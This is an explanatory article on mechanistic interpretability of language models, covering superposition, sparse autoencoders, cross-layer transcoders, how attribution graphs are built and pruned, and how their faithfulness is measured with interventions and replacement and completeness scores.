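# Open problems in mechanistic interpretability of language models, and whether attribution graphs are faithful

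## What does it mean to explain a model's computation, and when is the explanation faithful?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Most current work concerns large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which predict how a text continues. Developers design the training procedure, but training sets the model's parameters, often many billions of numbers, and no person writes the methods the finished model uses to answer a question. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the field's task to turning a complicated binary file back into readable source code.

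A researcher with access to a model can read every parameter, record every intermediate number and repeat any run exactly, and still not understand how the model produces its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes this gap using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches the goal, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers know the implementation of a neural network almost completely, since it consists largely of matrix multiplications. They usually don't know the algorithm, which need not resemble anything a person would do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock.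 The network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

### Input words, internal features and self-reports

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Input attribution methods explain this by scoring each word of the input by its influence on the answer, and here "Colosseum" would presumably score highest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes input attribution as useful for debugging and a first audit. It shows which words mattered but not what the model did with them. Different methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and some have turned out to be insensitive to the model's parameters.

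Another option is to ask the model, or to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers (its "chain of thought"). The reply usually sounds sensible. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way language models learn favours self-explanations that convince people over ones that accurately describe how the model reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that a persuasive account can hide a real fault, such as a spurious correlation or an unsupported use of evidence.

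A feature is a learned unit inside the model's computation, meant to represent one concept or one step. Attribution to internal features estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. Its most detailed form is the attribution graph, which diagrams these contributions for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws such graphs from a substitute model that imitates parts of the original, so a graph could describe the substitute accurately but the original poorly.

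Attribution graphs are in some tension with the field's wider aim. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the older question of why a model made a particular decision from the question that motivates mechanistic interpretability, which is how a model solves a general class of problems. A graph for one prompt explains a particular decision, so claims about the whole class need further evidence.

### From text to output scores

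Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

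In each layer, attention heads first work in parallel to move information between positions, so that the vector at "in" can pick up something about "Colosseum". A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each position draws on earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues stress that this pattern is separable from the information the head moves, so the two can be studied independently. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately through units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (a common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero) and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result.

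Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the whole layer in two equations. In simplified notation, with x for the residual stream at one position, they are:

x′ = x + the sum of all attention heads' outputs

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. In the example, "Rome" has the highest logit.

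Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the components' outputs, and a researcher can ask how much of a logit came from each term. This decomposition fails at the nonlinear steps, because an MLP neuron's output does not split neatly into contributions from its inputs, and the attention pattern depends on the text.

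### From neurons to features

A single neuron in a language model often has no single meaning, even though neurons look like the natural parts to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and knowing that it is active reveals very little about what the model is computing.

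The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely present, the network stored more features than it had dimensions, in directions that overlapped. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. But rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise, so the network can still do better by storing the extra features.

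But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron without any superposition. Whether or not superposition is the cause, polysemantic neurons gave researchers a reason to look for other units, though Ameisen and colleagues note that attribution graphs built on neurons can still give useful insights.

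The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network that takes in a model's activations, the numbers at some point in the computation, and learns to rewrite them as a sum of a few active features:

activations ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each f is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given token. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total activity of the features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of their small model. After training, people label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

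A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output, so it imitates a step of computation where an SAE describes the state at one point. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ × (total feature activity),

in which TC(x) is the transcoder's output and λ sets how strongly training favours few active features. The gain is in tracing. Between an SAE feature before an MLP layer and one after it lie a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the connection measured on one input may not hold on the next. A transcoder's features take the place of those neurons. The price in readability seems small: in a blind comparison of 50 random features of each kind, from a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.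 That is a small sample, and it tests only whether people can make sense of the features. The main graphs of Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several layers.

Chris Olah, a co-author of several of these papers, later wrote that he had underappreciated how radical the switch from SAEs to transcoders was. An SAE describes what the activations contain, and an awkward description is hard to use but not misleading. Olah (2025) warns in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder can have readable features and a small error yet compute its output by a different mechanism from the layer it imitates. The two mechanisms might then produce different outputs on unfamiliar inputs.

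### Interventions

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple hypothetical example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". The claim that this circuit produces the answer is causal, and researchers test such claims by interfering with the model.

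Ablation removes or overwrites a component's activity. In the Nobel example, a researcher would set the neuron to zero, or to its average over many texts, and check whether the model still outputs "Prize". Activation patching overwrites activity with values saved from a different prompt. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the output of an MLP layer, insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and check whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Patching is more selective than ablation because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. A patch from the Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language. Steering adds to or scales a feature's activity, as when a researcher pushes the residual stream along a direction associated with refusal and the model starts to decline requests.

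Barez and colleagues point out that a direction can steer refusal without being the model's only or complete representation of it, and that the model may encode refusal in a complex way across many layers and components.

### Plausible, sufficient, necessary, faithful

Someone who asks whether an explanation is "right" may be asking any of four questions, and people often use evidence about one to answer another.

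An explanation's plausibility depends on its readers. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that human judgement can measure only plausibility, since people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, because the more plausible ones accompany correct answers, even though they are unrelated to how the model decided. Readers could similarly mistake a graph of features for a faithful explanation if its labels happen to form a sensible story.

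Sufficiency and necessity describe what happens when we intervene on a model. The model shows the behaviour on a clean prompt but not on a corrupted one. If inserting clean activity into part of the model during the corrupted run restores the behaviour, that part was sufficient to restore it. If inserting corrupted activity into the part during the clean run destroys the behaviour, the part was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with two imaginary circuits that neither result implies the other. In the first, the output requires both components A and B, so restoring A alone achieves nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. In the second, either component is enough, so restoring one works, but corrupting only one has no effect.

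In their Nobel circuit, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", so the neuron passes the sufficiency test. But its clean activity already contains the result of the earlier steps, so an explanation that stopped at the neuron would leave out the attention head, which is necessary. The choice of prompts also limits the result, because a component that behaves identically on both prompts will not show up, however much the answer depends on it.

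*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what researchers can conclude from such experiments. If activations at some layer predict refusal, refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

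In the sense that matters for attribution graphs, an explanation is faithful if the model works the way the explanation describes. Matching the model's outputs is not enough to show this, which Olah illustrates with sorting algorithms. Suppose the list is 5, 2, 4, 1, 3. Selection sort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next place, so after two rounds the list reads 1, 2, 4, 5, 3. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and inserts it into its place among those already handled, so after two insertions the list reads 2, 4, 5, 1, 3. Both finish with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and they agree on every other list of numbers too, so someone who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell which program was running.

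There are two ways to find out. One is to compare the intermediate states, which differ here from the first step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define "explanatory faithfulness" as how closely the intermediate activations an explanation gives at each layer match the model's own, on a stated range of inputs. They call agreement in outputs alone behavioural faithfulness, and *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction. Transcoders are trained to match the model one layer at a time, which gives some protection against divergence. Olah grants that two sorting algorithms whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same algorithm, but finds that transcoders can still diverge from the model within a single step.

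The other way is to disturb the computation partway through. If we change the first entry to 9 at the point described above and let both programs finish, selection sort returns 9, 2, 3, 4, 5, because it never revisits the positions it has filled. Insertion sort returns 1, 3, 9, 4, 5. Ameisen and colleagues test their substitute models on this principle, and use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how similarly the substitute and original models respond to perturbations.

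This problem occurs in practice with neural networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks on modular addition and found that small changes to the training settings or starting parameters led the networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same data. Some networks learned several solutions in parallel.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation simple enough for people to understand is an approximation of the model, so it loses information and will disagree with the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and criticize researchers for repeatedly using counterexamples to disprove faithfulness, a test that any such explanation will fail. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or even for a single input, and judge whether that is enough for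 its intended use.

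## How is an attribution graph made?

Most attribution graphs follow the method that Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published in March 2025. Researchers train a transcoder to imitate a model's MLP layers, substitute it for those layers, and correct the modified model so that it matches the original exactly on one prompt. They then calculate how much each active transcoder feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the weak contributions. Finally, they label and group the remaining features by hand.

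### The cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features for each layer of the model it imitates. A feature in layer 3 reads the residual stream at layer 3 and adds to the output of MLP layer 3 and of every MLP layer after it. At one token position, the reading step is

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

where xₖ is the residual stream at layer k and Eₖ is the encoder, a matrix with one row per feature. Multiplying a feature's row by the stream gives a single number, the feature's pre-activation, which is large when the stream points in the direction of that row. JumpReLU replaces this number with zero if it is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. The resulting list, aₖ, holds the activity of every feature in layer k.

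The writing step is

ŷₖ = D(1→k)a₁ + D(2→k)a₂ + … + D(k→k)aₖ

Here ŷₖ is the CLT's estimate of the output of MLP layer k, and D(j→k) is the decoder matrix through which features in layer j write to layer k. Each feature therefore has one activity but a different output vector for each layer it writes to. The version of these equations in *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) also adds constant vectors (biases) at both steps.

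Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

reconstruction loss = Σₖ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖²

sparsity penalty = λ Σₖ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖dₖᵢ‖ · aₖᵢ)

The first term sums, over all layers k, the squared distance between the CLT's estimate and the MLP layer's output yₖ. The second term sums a penalty for every feature i in every layer. The penalty depends on the feature's activity aₖᵢ and on ‖dₖᵢ‖, the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its output vectors. Without ‖dₖᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the output vectors to match, which would leave the CLT's output unchanged.

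Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1: tanh(0.1) is about 0.1, tanh(1) is about 0.76 and tanh(3) is almost 1. Making a strong feature stronger therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty, while activating another feature adds up to λ, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. The constant c determines how soon the curve flattens, and λ determines how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The penalty keeps graphs small, but it can favour a simpler mechanism than the model's own.

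Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. In the largest CLTs, an average of 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) let features write to many layers because models amplify the same information in several layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so older information shrinks in proportion unless later layers amplify it. A per-layer transcoder (PLT), whose features write only to their own layer, needs a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph contains a path of seven features in a row that all represent Copenhagen, while the CLT graph collapses them into features in layer 1. This makes the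 graph much easier to read, but it departs from the order in which the original model computes.

CLTs take a lot of compute to train. For a model with L layers, a CLT has about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features. Ameisen's team estimated that training a CLT with two million features for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Training one with five million features for the nine-billion-parameter version would take more than 3,800 hours.

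### From the replacement model to the local replacement model

The replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers but replaces each MLP layer's output with the CLT's estimate. Small errors build up because an inaccurate output at one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was trained only on inputs from the original model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

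A graph of this model would often explain an answer that the original model didn't give. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record, at every layer and token position, the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the CLT's estimate. If the real output is (2.0, 1.0) and the estimate is (1.7, 1.2), the difference is (0.3, −0.2). They add this difference, called an error term, to the CLT's estimate as a constant.

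They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. In normalisation, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a layer uses it. The divisor normally depends on the stream, but in the local replacement model it is a fixed number.

On that prompt, every activation and logit in the local replacement model now matches the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is weak evidence that the replacement model is faithful. Even if the transcoders always output zero, the models would match, because the error terms would supply the MLP layers' entire output.

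A small error term doesn't guarantee that the CLT computes the same function as the original MLP layer. Suppose part of an MLP layer doubles its input, and the CLT has learned to add 2 instead. On an input of 3, the layer outputs 6 and the CLT outputs 5, so an error term of 1 corrects the CLT's output to 6. If we change the input to 4 and keep the error term fixed, the layer outputs 8 but the corrected CLT outputs 7. Ameisen's team compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. They therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by perturbing the original model.

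### Why the edges are exact sums

An attribution graph has four types of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. An edge measures one node's direct effect on a later node, leaving out any effect that passes through other features. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

Freezing makes these effects easy to calculate. With a fixed attention pattern, an attention head only multiplies vectors from earlier positions by fixed matrices and adds up the results. Normalisation is division by a constant. Features add fixed output vectors in proportion to their activity, so the only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds. A feature's pre-activation is then a sum of separate contributions from earlier nodes (plus a constant if the CLT has biases), and each contribution is an edge:

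edge from s to t = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the activity of the source feature s, and the virtual weight w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the pre-activation of the target t. Tokens and error nodes have no activity, so the calculation uses their vectors directly.

The simplest case is two features at the same token position with only the residual stream between them. The virtual weight is then the dot product of the source's output vectors (those written before the target's layer) with the target's encoder row. Dunefsky and colleagues had already used this product for per-layer transcoders, and they emphasised that it is the same for every prompt, so that only the source's activity varies. When the effect also travels through attention heads, the formula becomes

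w(s→t) = Σₖ dₛ(k) · J(k→t) · eₜ

where dₛ(k) is the vector that s writes to layer k, eₜ is the target's encoder row, and J(k→t) is a matrix that adds up every route through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The frozen attention weights are part of J, so this virtual weight is valid only for the prompt in question.

Before this method, researchers could measure a feature's importance by switching it off and running the model again, which takes one run for every active feature, or estimate it from gradients, which is faster but less accurate. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) explains that with the nonlinear steps frozen, a single backward pass from a target gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. A backward pass is the calculation, also used in training, that works back from one number in a network to everything that fed into it.

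An attribution graph is exact only for the substitute model and only for one prompt. In a joint account of the method by several research groups, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe graphs as "execution traces", or records of a single run, rather than general algorithms.

### Influence and pruning in a five-node graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to find the nodes that matter most to the answer. A small invented graph for "The Colosseum is in" shows how this works. It has one token, one error node, two features (labelled "Italy" and "say Rome") and the output "Rome".

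| Target | Source | Edge | Share of target's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Italy" | token "Colosseum" | 3 | 0.75 |
| "Italy" | error node | 1 | 0.25 |
| "say Rome" | "Italy" | 4 × 1 = 4 | 0.80 |
| "say Rome" | error node | −1 | 0.20 |
| output "Rome" | "Italy" | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0.25 |
| output "Rome" | "say Rome" | 3 × 1 = 3 | 0.75 |

The edges into "Italy" add up to 4. We assume this is above the threshold for "Italy", so its activity is 4. The virtual weight from "Italy" to "say Rome" is 1, so the edge between them is 4 × 1 = 4. The error node subtracts 1, so the activity of "say Rome" is 3. The output's logit is 1 + 3 = 4.

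To get the last column, Ameisen and colleagues drop the minus signs and divide each edge by the total for its target. These shares form a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A holds the one-step effects, A² the effects of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them up:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum is finite because edges only run forwards. In this example no path has more than three steps.

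The row of B for "Rome" gives each node's influence on the output:

- "say Rome" has an influence of 0.75, all of it direct.
- "Italy" has 0.25 directly and 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 through "say Rome", which makes 0.85.
- The token has 0.75 × 0.85 ≈ 0.64, all through "Italy".
- The error node has 0.25 × 0.85 through "Italy" and 0.20 × 0.75 through "say Rome", or about 0.36 in total.

The influences of the token and the error node add up to 1, because every path starts at one of them. So more than a third of the influence on this answer comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret. When a graph has several likely next tokens, the method averages their rows, weighting each row by its token's probability.

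Influence ignores whether an effect is positive or negative. In the example, the error node raises "Italy" and lowers "say Rome", and the two effects nearly cancel. Removing the node would lower the logit only from 4 to 3.75, despite its influence of 0.36. Influence is a reasonable way to choose which nodes to examine, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing one.

Pruning keeps the most influential nodes. Without the error node, the three other sources in the example would still account for 86% of the total influence. By default, Ameisen's team keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share by its target's influence, and keep the edges that account for about 98% of the total score. They chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

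The threshold greatly affects what a reader sees. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", the pruned graph has 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%. For long prompts, researchers often can't compute the full graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a 2026 paper that uses the method, traces back from only the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory.

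### How a model completes "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrated the method on a prompt about an invented organisation. They gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG", which is a single token.

The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features for its first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These lead to features such as "say DA_" and "say DAG", and then to the output. Features for being inside an acronym, or inside one that starts with N, also promote the answer. "National" has hardly any influence. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

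This account is tidy partly because the researchers grouped features together. Three separate features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. The researchers merged them into one group, or "supernode", because all three promote the same later nodes and only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt. The "say D_" supernode contains six features, and "say _A" contains only one.

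No fixed rule determines these groups. The researchers merged features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar outputs or had similar edges, depending on the claim they wanted to illustrate. No automatic clustering method they tried covered all the groupings they needed. In another graph, about Michael Jordan, the supernode for his name includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers also left out of their simplified diagrams parts of the graph that they considered necessary but dull, and they did not measure how much of the answer the remaining parts explain.

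Labels can also be wrong. To label a feature, researchers read the texts on which it is active, look at the tokens it promotes, and check its edges. For addition, they could check their labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes. For example, they had labeled one feature as representing a sum ending in 5, but it detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Few topics allow such a complete check, so similar mistakes in other graphs would be hard to notice.

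The team tested their account of the acronym on the original model by reversing the activity of one supernode at a time, with attention still frozen. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its letter, and "say DA_" fell when they reversed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. But reversing "say _A" had little effect on the output until they made the intervention five times stronger. They also chose the range of layers for each supernode where the intervention reduced the logit most. The tests therefore support the order and direction of the steps better than their size.

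### Open tools and models

Other researchers can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku or Anthropic's 18-layer model, so independent work depends on open models. The main tool is Circuit Tracer, a library that Hanna and colleagues describe. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it. Anthropic credits the group Decode Research with connecting it to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can enter a prompt and get a graph without writing code. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs there by the time Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen wrote their joint account.

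The library first supported two small models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), and Hanna and colleagues later ran it on models with up to 14 billion. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used its interface to draw and annotate graphs. By spring 2026, the library's page on PyPI, the Python package index, listed transcoders for Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (up to 27 billion) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (20 billion). Most of these were per-layer transcoders, but cross-layer ones were available for GPT-OSS and the small Gemma 2 and Llama models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as text.

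EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, wrote a separate library called Attribute, which supports CLTs. Draye and colleagues released CLT-Forge for training CLTs. They trained one with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Storage was also an obstacle. The recorded activations for this run would have filled about 20 terabytes, but compression reduced that to about 4.

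In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire rebuilt the method from scratch to test whether it would recover a mechanism that researchers already knew. The team trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small and drew a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons in this model that promote years later than the starting year. The graph contained features that are active just before larger numbers. But unlike the neurons, the feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted high numbers whatever the starting year, so it would support "62" even if the war had started in 1790.

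According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, the rebuilds reproduced many of the original findings, along with some uninterpretable nodes and missing steps. They add that the behaviours studied in small models are often less interesting than those in Haiku.

### Automatic labels

Reading graphs by hand is slow, which limits how many prompts anyone can study. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposed a way to group features with less human labour. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process, from tracing to writing labels. Their system traces the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, although the labelling steps would work with either.

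ADAG describes each neuron with two lists of numbers, one for how much each earlier token contributes to the neuron's activity and one for how much the neuron contributes to each likely next token. The usual approach of reading the text around the point where a neuron is active misses distant causes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained less and less of a neuron's activity after the first three layers.

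The system then groups neurons that are similar on both lists, so neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions end up in different groups. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs for standard clustering methods. A person still chooses the number of groups.

To label each group, one language model proposes a description and another tries to predict the group's numbers from that description alone. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers. On eight groups that people had put together for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, ADAG's labels averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while an expert's averaged 0.78 and 0.65. The comparison is biased towards ADAG because it kept the best of 20 attempts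 at each label, as judged by the same score.

Arora and colleagues also ran the full system on this question. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When they switched off a group labelled "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 53% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22%, which fits the label well.

A harder test used a prompt in which a rushed user has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers traced more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then switched off or doubled each group's activity on the original prompt, generated 50 replies for each setting, and had another model judge them. Without any intervention, 28% of replies gave harmful advice.

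| Automatic label | Harmful replies, group off | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group behaves as its label suggests, although switching it off also made 21% of the replies incoherent. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint. Few people would have guessed that this word influences medical advice. But switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them. Both results are the opposite of what the labels suggest. ADAG scores a label by how well it predicts a group's calculated contributions. It doesn't test the effect of intervening on the group, so a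 label can score well and still mislead readers about what the group does.

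## How is faithfulness tested, and how do attribution graphs score?

Scores for whole graphs can mislead in the same way as scores for automatic labels. Many are calculated within the substitute model and measure how much of its computation passes through readable features. Experiments on the original model are more informative but take longer, and papers that introduce new transcoders often report only the calculated scores.

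### How closely the transcoder imitates the model

Without error terms, the best replacement model for the 18-layer model agrees with the original's most likely next token only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on excerpts from a public text collection, using only places where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, since very confident predictions tend to be trivial. Agreement on unfiltered text would probably be higher.

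Reconstruction error is the squared distance between the CLT's estimate of an MLP output and the real output, as a share of the real output's size or variance. It is measured one layer at a time, with the original model's activations as the CLT's input, so errors can't build up across layers. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had an average error of about 11.5%. The CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had three times as many features and an error of 21.7%.

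A CLT's error can vary widely between layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers. Averaged over layers, these left 27% to 32% of the variance unexplained. In the version that allowed ten active features in every layer, the unexplained share was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, above 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. Ameisen's team found the more abstract features of their own models in the middle layers, so the errors may be largest where readers most want an explanation.

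Adding features reduces the unexplained variance, but slowly. In the range that Zhuo and colleagues tested, doubling the number of features lowered it by about 11% of its value, and doubling the number active at once lowered it by about 9%. If the first trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 76 times as many features.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two further scores describe the graph itself. Both use the influence values from the previous section.

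The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens and reaches the output through features alone. It equals the total influence of the tokens, which was 0.64 in the invented graph for "The Colosseum is in".

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node v that receives input, let f(v) be the share of the input that doesn't come from error nodes. The score averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes that matter more to the answer:

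completeness = Σᵥ influence(v) × f(v) / Σᵥ influence(v)

The output has a weight of 1. In the Colosseum graph, features supply all of the input to the output, 80% of the input to "say Rome" and 75% of the input to "Italy". The score is (1 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.85), or about 0.86.

Ameisen and colleagues compare a CLT graph and a PLT graph for a single prompt, which the model completes with "telephone". The CLT graph has a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80, while the PLT graph has 0.37 and 0.78. CLT graphs also scored higher on average across 260 prompts. Switching from PLTs to CLTs helped more than any other change to the method, and adding features brought large but diminishing gains.

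The two graphs have almost the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because their paths differ in length. Errors supply about a fifth of the input at each step, so a longer path keeps less of its influence free of errors. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the answer had 2.3 steps in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. Raising each graph's completeness to the power of its average path length gives 0.60 for the CLT (0.80 to the power 2.3) and 0.40 for the PLT (0.78 to the power 3.7), close to their replacement scores. This estimate is rough because the path lengths and scores come from different prompts, but it suggests that much of the CLT's advantage comes from taking fewer steps, and the original model may not take those shortcuts.

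Readers also rarely see the graph that was scored. For the prompt about the International Advanced Security Group, completeness fell from 0.87 in the largest pruned graph to 0.70 with default pruning and 0.58 in the smallest.

Several groups have since calculated these scores on open models. Draye and colleagues report approximate values for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Zhuo and colleagues averaged over 100 prompts and kept only those where the model correctly predicted a fairly rare word that had not yet appeared in the text.

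| Source | Model and transcoder | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, CLT, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer model, PLT, one prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLT | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, best of four CLTs | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base, lowest score among the four | 0.577 | 0.889 |

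The rows are not strictly comparable because the prompts, number of active features and model depth all differ. Still, even with the best CLT, nearly two fifths of the influence on an answer in the largest of the open models passes through at least one error node.

### What the calculated scores leave open

Neither score involves an experiment on the original model. A perfect score also wouldn't make a graph useful. For example, a graph built from all of a model's own neurons would have a replacement score of 1 because there would be nothing to reconstruct, but nobody could read it.

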